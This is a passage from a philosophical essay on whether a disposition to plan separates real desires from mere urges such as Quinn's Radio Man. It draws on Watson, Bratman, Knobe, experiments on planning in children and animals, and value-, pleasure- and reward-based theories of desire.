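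Watson therefore bases his own account on values, which he says are the principles and ends that a person would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. The strength of her desires may not match her values, as when she most wants what she thinks second best. She may also want to do something she sees no value in at all. Watson's examples are a woman with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Watson thinks compulsive behaviour is distinctive because the desires behind it are similarly independent of the person's values. A kleptomaniac's desires to steal, for example, operate more or less regardless of what he judges worth doing.

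Watson says the woman *desires* to drown her child, but he uses the word for almost any motive that can explain an intentional action. Under the planning test, her motive would count as a mere urge if it passes when the crying stops and she does nothing to arrange another opportunity. She also doesn't value the child's death, but the test doesn't depend on that. Watson also describes a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. If these persistent inclinations led him to arrange his business trips around a city where he could indulge them, they would count as desires under the test, however sincerely he condemned them.

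Another of Watson's observations makes the test harder to apply. An unsatisfied desire can be so unpleasant that it gives a person a reason to get rid of it, either by satisfying it or by other means, such as tranquillisers or a cold shower. Imagine that Radio Man suffers unbearable tension whenever a switch doesn't work, and starts carrying batteries to prevent it. He now has a policy that keeps radios on. But if a pill would relieve the tension more easily, he would carry pills instead. His policy is evidence that he wants relief, and that he wants radios on at most as a means to it. So we need to know whether he would keep the policy if he could get rid of the urge another way.

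Values are also an imperfect guide to where someone stands. Watson notes that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she sincerely calls something worthwhile and regrets it afterwards. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, he raises a further problem for Frankfurt, which is that the indoctrinated citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. He admits that this problem applies equally to his own essay.

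### Self-governing policies

Bratman tries to explain endorsement with the same concepts he uses to explain planning. A self-governing policy, in his sense, is a policy about how much weight to give a motive in one's own deliberation. Millgram illustrates the general idea with a university department about to hire someone. Its committee decides to give a great deal of weight to each applicant's research area, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore applicants' rank. The committee has then settled what will count as a reason for choosing an applicant before it chooses one.

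An individual can do the same. The dieter's rule against cake is an ordinary policy about what to eat. She might also have a self-governing policy of giving her appetite for cake no weight when she chooses a dessert. With only the ordinary policy, she can regard each slice she turns down as a small loss that the benefits of the diet outweigh. With the self-governing policy, she would still like the cake, but her desire for it doesn't enter into her choice.

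On this theory, a person identifies with a desire if she has a self-governing policy of letting it set ends for her, with some particular weight. She values something if she wants it and has a policy of treating that desire as a justification for acting. Millgram sets out several conditions on the policy. It must guide her deliberation, and it must support its own influence. A department's policy of deciding procedure by consensus would support itself in this way if there were a consensus for the policy. The person's policy must also not conflict with her other self-governing policies, a condition Bratman calls being satisfied with the policy. And she must not have adopted it merely because having it is expedient, for example because someone paid her to.

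A self-governing policy is still only one of the person's attitudes, so Watson could ask his question again. Bratman's answer depends on what such policies do over time. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he picks out three features of adult human beings. They reflect on their motives, they form plans and policies, and they see themselves as agents who last through time and complete what they begin. His argument for the authority of self-governing policies brings these features together, roughly as follows:

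1. Being the same person over time consists partly in psychological continuity, which includes the links between earlier intentions and later actions as well as memories.
2. Self-governing policies last a long time and coordinate a person's other plans, so they contribute a great deal to this continuity.
3. Such policies therefore help to make her a single agent who persists through time.
4. Their function is also to settle which motives are to count as reasons for her.
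5. So when one of these policies gives a motive weight, or denies it weight, it settles where *she* stands on that motive.

The argument's first step comes from John Locke's view of personal identity, which modern philosophers have extended from memory to other mental states. The argument is attractive partly because it does not require a further self who inspects the person's motives and chooses between them. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, says he wants to avoid appealing to "a little person in the head who is pulling the strings".

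That paper also explains why governing oneself from moment to moment is not enough. In an example Bratman takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he cannot rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay, then later decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself at each moment, but switching breaks the connection between his earlier plan and his later conduct. If he had kept to his first decision, he would have been acting "together" with himself at other times, partly as two people do when they carry out a shared plan. Bratman allows for changes of detail. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law has still kept to her larger plan of getting a degree.

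Self-government also takes more than successful self-control. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't go to the sirens. Bratman says Ulysses manages himself over time but doesn't govern himself when the sirens call, because the ropes hold him back. Similarly, a dieter governs herself when she refuses biscuits because of her policy, since she is relying on her own standpoint. If she has given her husband the key to the biscuit tin, she is relying on the lock instead. She may want the biscuits equally in both cases.

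### Can someone be estranged from her own policies?

The step from 3 and 4 to 5 is the most doubtful, because a policy may do a great deal to organise someone's life even though she no longer believes in it. Watson describes a person who is averse to divorce because of her upbringing, though she sees no justification for staying married. Suppose this aversion led her, years ago, to adopt a policy of giving no weight to thoughts of leaving. The policy has organised her life for decades, but on Watson's view her present judgement determines where she stands, and the policy is an obstacle to acting on it.

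Bratman could reply that her policy fails one of his conditions, but it is not obvious which one, since she may have no other self-governing policy that conflicts with it. He could add that a policy has authority only if it agrees with the person's considered judgement about what is worth doing. That would deal with the case but concede much of what Watson wanted.

Millgram has a different worry about policies people adopt for convenience. Plans are useful partly because they settle choices that a person's values leave open, such as which of two equally good roads to take. Millgram thinks this is even more true of policies about what to count as a reason. But then many of these policies will be at least partly expedient, and the agent may not be able to take them seriously. He compares them with resolutions professors go along with in department meetings. A committee may resolve not to consider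 candidates' strengths in history, and its members may comply while knowing that those strengths matter. They are only playacting, and the resolution doesn't express what any of them thinks.

The case of Sartre's young man suggests a reply. His values don't settle whether he should stay or fight. Yet if he stays and makes his mother's needs central to his later decisions, he isn't pretending that they matter, because he already thought they did. The committee member, by contrast, treats as irrelevant something she believes is relevant. So a policy can settle a question that a person's values leave open without requiring her to pretend. But this reply covers only policies that give weight to things she already thinks important. It doesn't help with a policy whose content she would reject if she considered it by itself.

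Millgram's main objection is to the idea of a unified life. He argues that human beings are "serial hyperspecializers", who specialise intensively in one thing and later in another, so they normally live in segments. Bratman's theory can accommodate many such changes, since a new specialism may still fall under an older, more general policy, just as tort law fell under the plan to get a law degree. It has more difficulty with someone who discovers that she has been wrong "all the way down" about what matters. If her oldest policies settle where she stands, it is hard to see how *she* could decide to replace them. Bratman can reply that policies are stable but not fixed, and that a person can reconsider one when she has a special reason to. But if her policies also determine what she counts as a reason, she may be unable to recognise a reason to reconsider them.

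None of these objections threatens the third conditional, which depends only on whether a policy serves the object of the person's motive, not on whether it settles where she stands. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, holds that there can be stable intentions without action that is fully attributable to the agent, as in the case of "an unwilling but planning addict". If there are such people, their motives meet the planning test for desire without meeting the conditions that Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman set for endorsement.

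### Which motive belongs to the "true self"?

Philosophers often support accounts of endorsement by appealing to how readers react to examples of addicts. Joshua Knobe, who has studied these reactions experimentally with George Newman and Paul Bloom, thinks the examples are misleading. In a December 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, he describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. Frankfurt's theory can explain this as being because she rejects the craving, and Watson's as being because it conflicts with her values.

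Knobe then reverses the case. Sandra now has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. She rejects her aversion just as she rejected her craving in the first version, but people tend to think that the aversion *does* belong to her true self. According to Knobe, experiments have found that people generally assume that a person's true self draws her towards what is good, and that they judge what is good by their own values. So they exclude the craving from her true self because they disapprove of heroin, whatever Sandra thinks of it.

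To separate these two influences, Knobe describes a case in which neither motive seems better than the other. Sandra is now a student with a strong desire to study subject A. Whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to concentrate on subject B and wishes she could stop wanting to study A. She sometimes finds herself up at night reading about A, and always decides afterwards that this was a mistake. Knobe reports that in cases like this, most people assign the *unreflective* desire to the agent's true self, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the traditional accounts.

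The post summarises the research without giving sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is or how much people vary. The research weakens the support that accounts of endorsement can draw from examples about heroin, but it doesn't refute Bratman. He wants to explain how a planning agent governs herself, and such an explanation could be correct even if most people use "true self" for something else.

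It also suggests a precaution for the planning test. Someone who says that an addict doesn't "really" want the drug may be expressing disapproval of the drug more than a view about the addict's mind. We can check for this by keeping the addict's plans the same and changing what they are for. If a man books a day off next month, saves money and turns down invitations in order to get heroin, we should say the same about his motive as we would if he had done all this to hear a string quartet.

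## Desires that produce no plans

A man who saves for months to buy heroin passes the planning test. But people also have desires that never lead them to plan anything. Someone may wish she had learned the piano as a child, or may like the idea of living by the sea but stay inland all her life for her job. If these are desires, then a desire doesn't need a link to planning, and we can't conclude that a state is a mere urge just because it produces no plans.

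The main reply is that the planning test concerns tendencies, and a tendency can exist without showing itself. This reply works for some of the counterexamples but not all.

### Packed glasses and rival desires

A wine glass wrapped in packing may survive a fall, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* its fragility, because it stops the glass from breaking without making it any tougher. Similarly, a desire might lead to no plans because something masks the tendency to plan, or because no occasion for planning ever triggers it.

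Suppose Paul would like to live by the sea, but his children live inland with their mother and he wants to be near them, so he never looks at houses on the coast. Then his children move to a seaside town, and within a week he is comparing cottages there. He may only be following them, but if he turns down a cheaper house two miles inland because it has no view of the water, the natural explanation is that he had wanted to live by the sea for some time. It would be hard to tell a masked desire from a new one without earlier signs, such as his choosing the seaside office when his firm offered him a month in either of two branches.

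A common view in the philosophy of mind rules out this reply. According to *Conflicts of Desire*, a paper by the philosopher Lauren Ashwell, functionalists generally assume that all of a person's mental states together determine what she is disposed to do. Her dispositions do not conflict, even if her desires do. On this view, Paul is disposed to stay inland, and he has no disposition to move to the coast that his other desires could mask.

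Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues instead that even an ordinary object can have conflicting dispositions, and that a person with conflicting desires has them too. Her example is wanting coffee for its taste while also wanting to go without it so she can sleep. Someone with both desires is disposed to drink the coffee and disposed to refrain, although she can't do both. If we extend this to planning, she may tend to buy beans for the week and also tend to keep them out of the house. A policy of drinking coffee only before noon would serve both desires.

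Maria Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, suggests that desires differ in an important way from the dispositions of inanimate things. One difference that limits the comparison with glass is that packing is separate from the glass, whereas Paul's love for his children is part of him. If he didn't care about them, he would be a rather different man, who might want different things. It is better to imagine a change in his circumstances that lets him have both.

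The reply could also apply too widely, since someone might claim that Radio Man wants radios to be on but that something masks this desire. Anyone who claims that a desire is masked should be able to say what masks it and what the person would do without the mask. We can do this for Paul but not for Radio Man, since no other motive kept Radio Man from buying the batteries.

The test can do little to tell a passing whim from an equally brief urge. Anna wants an ice cream as she walks past a van, but she sees the queue, keeps walking and has forgotten about it ten minutes later. It doesn't matter whether she would do anything today to get an ice cream next month, because she wanted one then and there. We can only ask whether she would have taken some preliminary step while the whim lasted, such as crossing the road to a cash machine. She probably would, but Radio Man also takes preliminary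 steps, such as looking for the plug when a switch doesn't work.

### Wishes that no action could serve

Sometimes a person makes no plans to satisfy a desire because there is nothing she could do. In *Whimsical Desires*, Tony Milligan calls such desires *helpless*. Examples are a widow's desire to have her husband back and a desire for the sun to shine on a certain day in the distant future. Milligan calls a helpless desire *whimsical* if the person sees no value in its object for its own sake and doesn't think she needs it for her life to go well, which is clearly not true of the widow.

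Untriggered dispositions explain the widow's case well. If she came to believe that someone could bring her husband back, she would start making arrangements that day. Whimsical desires are harder to explain this way, and it is tempting to say that they aren't desires at all.

Milligan answers with a story about two friends. One has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is H2O. The other has no interest in planets but very much wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O. Milligan says this desire has a "borrowed seriousness", because the second friend has it for the first friend's sake. He can't do anything to satisfy it, and it needn't make him feel frustrated or gaze at the night sky. Milligan concludes that the second friend could have the desire without being disposed to do anything.

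A defender of the test might say that the person with the desire *would* act if he believed he could affect the matter. Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to have. He starts with Galen Strawson's point that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first made it into a person who likes Wagner. Milligan adds that the triggers can't include changes in someone's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. For example, we shouldn't say that Gandhi was disposed to commit serial murder because he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable. Milligan says that a person who would act if his beliefs changed in these ways has, at most, a disposition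 to acquire a disposition.

The Gandhi example supports only part of this rule. We would have to change Gandhi's ends to make him think murder desirable, but a person can learn how to get something without changing her ends. The rest of the rule would also apply to ordinary planning. Before Ruth reads the notice about the power cut, she doesn't believe that buying batteries on Tuesday will help her hear voices on Thursday. According to Milligan's rule, she isn't yet disposed to buy them, only disposed to become so. Perhaps that is the right way to describe her, but being disposed to become disposed is enough for the planning test, which is about how people form intentions when they learn new facts.

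The story is more troublesome than the rule. Suppose the friend came to believe that he could turn Torter into H2O by pressing a button. He might well not press it, because he wants the paper's success to come from its author having discovered the truth, and changing the planet to match the paper would spoil that. So his desire might not lead to a plan even if he thought one was available, and it isn't obvious that anything is masking the desire. We could say that he really wants Torter to have been H2O all along. But then his desire is partly about the past, and it is very hard to say what a sensible person would do if he believed he could change the past.

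So planning does not seem necessary for desire, if "desire" covers wishes like these. But we can still use the test if we apply it only to states that move people to act. The friend's wish does not move him to act, so nobody would mistake it for an urge.

### Children who cannot yet plan

Young children are harder to set aside, because their desires clearly move them to act. A two-year-old will climb onto a chair to reach a biscuit, but we can't expect her to plan for next week's biscuits. We could say that she would plan if she had an adult's abilities, but that is uncomfortably close to saying that the chemicals would applaud. Nor can we say that her tendency to plan is masked, because only a tendency she already has can be masked.

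Psychologists often study the beginnings of planning with a test that Endel Tulving based on a story, retold in *Children's mental time travel into the future* (2024). A girl dreams that she is at a party where everyone else is eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she didn't bring a spoon. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed.

*A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014) describes a version with three- and four-year-olds. The experimenter shows a child how a key of a certain shape opens a box of stickers, and the child opens it twice herself. The experimenter then swaps the key for a broken one and takes her to another room to play games. After fifteen minutes, the child sees four keys of different shapes. In studies of this kind, four-year-olds tend to choose the item they will need and three-year-olds do not, according to *What Human Planning Can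 Tell Us About Animal Planning* (2020). Yet three-year-olds can choose the right tool if they need it at once, as *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function and language in young children* (2020) reports. The younger children clearly want the stickers, even if they don't choose the key they will need to get them.

### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Animals obviously want things too, but whether they plan is disputed. If some of them do, the objection covers fewer creatures.

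Raby and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments in 2007 with scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. On six consecutive days, each bird had access to one of two compartments. One had food during the first two hours, and the other had none until later. The food was powdered so the birds couldn't hide it. On the sixth evening, the experimenters let them hide whole pieces of food in both compartments for the first and only time. According to *Time in mind* (2026), the eight birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, the two compartments offered different foods, and the birds tended to store in each the food it lacked.

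These birds had never hidden food in the compartments before, so they can't have been repeating something that had been rewarded there. But jays might tend to spread each kind of food around whether or not they are thinking about breakfast, because this would limit their losses to a thief who found one store. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments designed to separate these explanations. Six Eurasian jays completed each experiment.

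In the second experiment, a bird visited compartments A, B and C in turn for nine days and found food every other day. A bird that found food on the first day would find it twice in A, once in B and twice in C. If the pattern continued, the bird would be in A on the tenth day with nothing to eat. A bird that planned for the next day would therefore store most food in A, while one that was evening out the supply across compartments would store most in B.

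The jays did neither with any consistency. The statistical analysis gave a probability of 0.72 to the explanation that the compartment made no difference, 0.16 to spreading food around and 0.002 to planning. Amodio and colleagues caution that each bird had only one test trial, that its daily visits lasted fifteen minutes rather than the two hours in the scrub-jay experiment, and that wild jays rarely meet supplies that change so quickly. They think they could have missed a moderate effect, though not a very large one.

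The scrub-jay result also did not replicate in Canada jays, as *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes. The original finding remains striking, but basing a claim about birds in general on eight scrub-jays would be risky.

### Apes, ravens and the value of a tool

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes two experiments in which animals had to save a tool. Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among the useful tool and three useless objects, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time. The ape went to a waiting room and came back after one hour, or fourteen hours in one of the experiments. It could then get the reward if it had taken the right tool. The apes chose the useful tool more often than chance.

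Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) trained ravens to put a stone into an apparatus and to exchange a bottle cap with a human for food. The ravens later chose between the useful object and three useless ones, and had to wait fifteen minutes or seventeen hours before using it. In some trials they could instead choose a small piece of food to have at once, so a random choice would be correct 20% of the time. The ravens did better than the apes, and were nearly perfect in the last experiment, where they could use the object immediately.

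Lind shows that a fairly simple learning process could produce much the same behaviour. In his model, an animal learns the value of doing something when it sees a certain object, and also learns a value for the object itself. It updates an object's value, *w*, by this rule:

Δ*w* = α(*u* + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u* and *w*′ are the inborn and learned values of whatever comes next, and α is the speed of learning. Lind sets α at 0.2 and the inborn value of the main food reward at 6. If the value of the apparatus starts at zero, it rises to 1.2 after the first reward, to 2.16 after the second, and gradually approaches 6. Because picking up the tube leads to the apparatus, the tube also gains value. Eventually the animal picks up the tube even when the apparatus is out of reach, without imagining what will happen later.

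Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment and reproduced the main patterns in the real results, including the ravens' greater success. The ravens had had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed the learned value of objects from the model, the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food. The model did less well on an experiment that Mulcahy and Call included to rule out conditioning, in which apes got the reward for bringing the tool back without having to use it. The real apes brought the right tool only 2 times out of 16, fewer than the model predicted, though Lind thinks the result is hard to interpret.

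He concludes only that learning of this kind *could* explain both experiments, but that is enough to make them poor evidence for the first conditional of the planning test. If the tube itself has become attractive, the ape may be grabbing it much as Radio Man reaches for a switch, and the grab happens to be useful an hour later. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) similarly acknowledges that its own apes may have chosen an item because they had so often been rewarded for it.

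### Newer work

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) changed the order of events. Their crows first saw an apparatus with a reward in it, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Because the crows see the task before they choose, researchers can tell whether the birds choose a tool to suit it or take whichever tool has the most learned value. Boeckle and colleagues conclude that the crows plan for specific events.

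In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use to solve an extractive foraging task* (2026), 48 sanctuary bonobos could freely come and go around a log that held food. Over nine test days, 28 of them arrived at least once already carrying a tool or something they could make into one. Nobody had made them choose between objects, so this looks more like everyday planning. But they did it increasingly often as the days went on, which we would also expect if sticks gained value as Lind's tubes did.

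Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) tested a more demanding skill in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* They dropped food into a forked tube, so it could come out of either of two openings, and watched whether an elephant would cover both with its trunk. Only one of twelve elephants did so consistently, and even she covered both in just 89 of the 299 trials she did alone. The elephants still wanted the food enough to keep trying to catch pieces of apple or sugarcane for about 180 trials each.

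Researchers still disagree about the whole field. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, takes results with jays, apes and ravens as evidence that animals can plan for needs they don't yet have. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* (2024), the greatest challenge in such experiments is ruling out a present desire for the reward. But the planning test doesn't require ruling out that desire. When Ruth decides on Monday to buy batteries for Thursday, she already wants to hear voices. An ape that wants grapes now, and saves a tool because it will be able to get some tomorrow, would also meet the first conditional.

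### Two ways to repair the test

We could make the test relative to a creature's abilities, so that a state would count as a desire if it drew on whatever capacity for planning the creature had. A four-year-old who wanted stickers would tend to choose the right key, whereas a three-year-old would only have to use a key that she needed now. This repair explains why Radio Man's case seems odd. He can plan well, but this motive doesn't draw on that ability.

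The first problem is that we need to know what a creature can do before we can interpret what it fails to do. With animals, we usually find out by seeing whether they prepare for something they want. If a raven ignores a tool, it may be unable to plan or may not want the food, so we need separate evidence that it wants the food, such as its eating the food whenever it can. And if Lind is right about how ravens choose their tools, we may think they can plan when they can't, and then wrongly expect their desires to produce plans.

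The second problem is that the test becomes too easy to pass for creatures that can't plan. A three-year-old might press every lift button he sees. He can't yet prepare for later needs, so his inclination to press them counts as a desire. Two years later he packs crayons for train journeys. He still presses every lift button he passes, but he does nothing to get near a lift. His inclination now counts as a mere urge, although all that has changed is his ability to plan for other things.

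The other repair is to treat a link to planning as a mark of one kind of desire. Ruth's desire for voices would be of this kind, while a toddler's desire for a biscuit and the friend's wish about Torter would not, but we could still call all three desires. This agrees better with how people talk, and we could say that ravens want food without first settling how they choose tools.

The drawback of the second repair is that failing the test would no longer show that someone has a mere urge, so we would need some other reason to deny that Radio Man has a desire. The first repair lets us keep the original verdict on Radio Man, and it seems the better choice for adults who can clearly plan. The second is safer for toddlers and most animals. If a dog that has never prepared for anything scratches at a cupboard, we can't tell from its lack of plans whether it wants the biscuits inside or just has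 an urge to scratch.

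## Other proposed marks of desire: attraction, value and reward

Other evidence might show whether the dog at the cupboard wants the biscuits, such as whether it wags its tail when someone takes down the tin or soon learns which cupboard to scratch at. Philosophers have proposed several features that desires have and mere urges lack, and most of these proposals don't make planning central. If one of those is right, planning may be only a common effect of desire, and Radio Man's failure to buy batteries would be a symptom of lacking the proposed feature.

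### Seeing something good in it

Quinn thought that Radio Man's act would make sense only if he saw some good in it. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), bases an account of desire on a similar idea. The idea that desiring something means evaluating it positively is much older, and Lauria and Deonna trace it at least to Aristotle.

In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, Copp and Sobel (2002) examine Scanlon's version. On his account, a person desires something if her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of it. His example is a man who looks eagerly at computer advertisements and keeps thinking about the features of the new models. The considerations only have to *seem* like reasons, so a former smoker can desire a cigarette while being sure there is no good reason to have one.

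This would explain why Radio Man is so baffling, since nothing about a playing radio seems to him to count in its favour. Scanlon also applies the idea to compulsive hand-washing. He thinks a compulsion to wash might amount to a desire, but only if, for example, the person constantly thinks her hands are dirty.

Babies are an obvious difficulty, because a baby can want its mother to pick it up long before it has the concept of a reason. Copp and Sobel say the same of a cat's desires. One reply is that the goodness belongs to the attitude and not to what the creature thinks. *Conative Phenomenology*, a blog post, describes wanting ice cream as already a way of being positively disposed towards it, not as a desire that the ice cream be good. A baby could have that attitude, but Scanlon can't easily use this reply, because he requires at least a vague grasp of some evaluative idea. Anyone who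 does use it needs some other way to find out whether Radio Man's state has the same positive character.

Copp and Sobel's other objection is more damaging. Suppose we give Radio Man the thoughts Scanlon says he lacks. Even when no radio is in sight, he keeps noticing the silence and seeing it as a reason to turn something on, and thoughts of how nice it would be if every radio were playing keep interrupting his rest. He might still say he has no desire to turn on radios, and go to a doctor to get rid of the thoughts, which could be the result of a brain tumour. Adding the thoughts to the urge seems to give him a second symptom rather than a desire.

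They suggest that the barest version of Radio Man lacks a "thick enough" set of dispositions. Someone who desires coffee ice cream is disposed to look for it, plan how to get some, notice it in shops, eat it and think about it. This comes close to the planning test, though planning is only one item on their list, and they don't say whether a person could have a desire without being disposed to plan.

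### Liking the outcome, or being drawn to it

Michael Smith thinks that Radio Man's case seems odd because people usually like things to be the way they are disposed to make them, whereas Radio Man turns the radio on but likes it no better than silence. In *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action*, Smith (2012) sets out the attractions of what he calls the standard story of action, which explains every action by a desire and treats desires as dispositions to behave. He can therefore say that Radio Man has a desire, in this sense, without the liking that normally goes with it. Anyone who wanted to separate desires from urges by liking would have to go further than Smith and make liking a condition of desiring.

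That stronger claim has some appeal because it explains why we feel that Radio Man gets nothing out of what he does, and it applies to babies and dogs without assuming that they have concepts. But people often want things they turn out not to like. Smithies and Weiss give the example of someone who longs to retire and then finds retirement boring. People can also enjoy something they dreaded, such as a cocktail party.

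Explaining desire in terms of pleasure also risks circularity. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, most philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, we can't use pleasure to explain what desire is. The post rejects that view and describes pleasure as a kind of representation that carries information about what is good for the organism. An account like this would avoid the circularity.

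The blog post *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* (2014) describes a view on which someone desires a thing if she is disposed to do what she believes necessary to bring it about, and has this disposition *because* she is disposed to take pleasure in the thought of it and displeasure in the thought of its absence. This view handles the case of the retired woman, who enjoyed the thought of retirement. It also requires that the disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure explain the disposition to act, so if Radio Man happened to enjoy the thought of music but would have reached for the switch regardless, his reaching would still come from an urge.

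Smithies and Weiss also consider how a prospect strikes the person beforehand. They hold that someone has a *basic* desire, meaning one she doesn't hold for any further reason, if she feels, or is disposed to feel, attracted to a prospect or averse to its absence. She needn't feel anything at the time. A woman absorbed in conversation at a salad bar can leave out the tomatoes because she would feel revulsion if she thought about eating one. The attraction can also be unpleasant, as in unrequited love.

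They use the same idea to distinguish attraction from compulsion. When someone feels compelled to do something, they say, the act seems inevitable, whereas when someone feels attracted to it, the act seems good. For example, someone about to vomit may feel an irresistible urge to do so without finding anything attractive in vomiting or unattractive in not vomiting.

The contrast is clear for vomiting, but many urges don't fit it so neatly. An itch can make scratching seem delightful, so on this account the urge to scratch is a desire, though it is also one of the clearest examples of an urge. The urge to straighten a stranger's picture usually doesn't feel inevitable, since people often resist it, and it may not feel attractive either. A crooked picture can just bother someone until she looks away, and it is hard to tell from the inside whether that is an aversion or something more like an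 itch.

### Smithies and Weiss's argument from reasons

Smithies and Weiss don't rest their account on how these feelings strike us. They argue from what gives people reasons to act. By a reason they mean something that makes an act rational to some degree, given the information the person has, even if other reasons outweigh it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if it is rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one.
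2. When Radio Man reflects, he finds nothing that counts in favour of turning on radios, so it is not rational for him to believe that he has a reason.
3. So Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios.
4. Every basic desire gives a person some reason to act, without needing support from further reasons.
5. If Radio Man had a desire to turn on radios, it would be basic, because turning them on serves no further end of his.
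6. So Radio Man has no desire to turn on radios.
7. Only feelings of attraction or aversion, and dispositions to have them, can give reasons in the way that the fourth premise requires.
8. So all basic desires are feelings of this kind or dispositions to have them.

They support the first premise partly by arguing that it explains why it is irrational to do what one thinks one has no good reason to do. They defend the second by arguing that Radio Man can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and that even once he knows about it, being disposed to do something does not count in favour of doing it. They reach the seventh premise by elimination. Unfelt dispositions are ruled out for the same reasons as Radio Man's. Seeing that someone is suffering does not by itself favour helping over not helping. And a belief that something is good gives a reason only if the person has grounds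 for the belief.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Smithies and Weiss argue that our everyday understanding of desire includes its role in both justifying and causing action, and that there are no grounds for a theory that keeps the causal role but drops the justifying one. They compare desire with perception. Seeing a cup on the table gives someone a reason to believe the cup is there, though she needs no reason for seeing it. In the same way, they say, basic desires are the starting points of practical reasoning.

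Many philosophers would reject the premise that a desire gives a reason just by being a desire. *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, by Ruth Chang, sets out their view that the value of a thing gives the reason, and wanting it adds nothing. For example, someone's reason for going out to buy ice cream is that eating it would be pleasant. Scanlon's example is exercise, which can be pleasant even for a man who doesn't want to go to the gym. On this view, no basic desire gives a reason by itself, so Radio Man's state could be a desire even though it gives him no reason.

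Smithies and Weiss reply that feeling attracted to something gives a person reason to believe that it has some value, and that this is enough to make acting on the attraction rational to some degree. They say this even of Donald Davidson's man with a yen to drink a can of paint, who in their view has a reason to drink it but a much stronger reason not to. This seems less convincing once the man is certain that drinking paint has no value. He then has no use for his yen as evidence of value, but he still feels it, and it would be strange to say that it is no longer a desire.

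Even someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires can reject the fourth premise. As *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* points out, all reasons could come from desires without all desires giving reasons, just as all bread comes from flour though not all flour becomes bread. So the fourth premise needs separate support, and the appeal to everyday understanding doesn't give it much. People readily call some desires silly or pointless. They may mean only that these desires give weak reasons, but it is hard to see why a desire couldn't be so pointless that it gives no reason at all.

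### Reward

Timothy Schroeder's overview for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories that define desire by action, by pleasure and by what he calls reward-based learning. He defends the third kind in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). A reward, in this sense, is anything that strengthens whatever led up to it, as a grape strengthened the apes' interest in the tube in Lind's model. Schroeder holds that wanting something consists in its being a reward for the creature that wants it, and that action and pleasure are common effects of wanting rather than part of what it is.

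The theory explains why these effects so often go together, since the brain's reward system influences both movement and feeling. It also allows for desires that no action could serve. A football fan can't affect the match, but a win can still act as a reward for her.

According to the reward theory, Radio Man desires to turn on radios only if doing so is a reward for him, and Quinn doesn't tell us whether it is. Suppose he regularly has to choose between two doors, with a silent radio behind only one of them. If turning on the radio is a reward for him, he should gradually come to prefer that door. If he never does, but still reaches for the switch as readily the hundredth time as the first, the theory implies that he has a mere urge. This test doesn't depend on what he feels or on whether he can plan.

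The main difficulty is that learning seems to be the wrong test of what someone wants now. Imagine that an illness stops a woman's brain from learning through reward but changes nothing else. She still looks forward to seeing her daughter on Sunday, and on Friday she buys a train ticket. On Schroeder's theory she doesn't want to see her daughter, because the visit can't strengthen anything. He could reply that such an illness would soon destroy her motivation and enjoyment too. That may well be true of human brains, but it concerns what keeps desires going, not what they are. Drugs may pose the opposite problem, if they can strengthen a person's tendency to take them without her enjoying them.

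### Refusing the contrast

David Lewis would think much of this effort unnecessary. In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1999) describes a voter whose university department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is the voter's old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly votes for Meane. Lewis says the voter has two desires, either of which can move him. His desire for Neiss's company is *warm*, meaning that he feels enthusiasm and takes pleasure in the prospect, while his desire for the best candidate is *cold*. On this account, the cold desire leads him to vote for Meane, so he isn't moved by a belief about what would be good against all his desires.

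Lewis is willing to use "desire" for every state that moves us. He admits that this may make it trivially true that only desires move people, but adds that it is still true. In this sense, Radio Man's state is a desire however little he plans, and a mere urge is one kind of desire. Adrian Piper quotes the passage in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* and remarks that we are free to use words however we like, as Humpty Dumpty observed.

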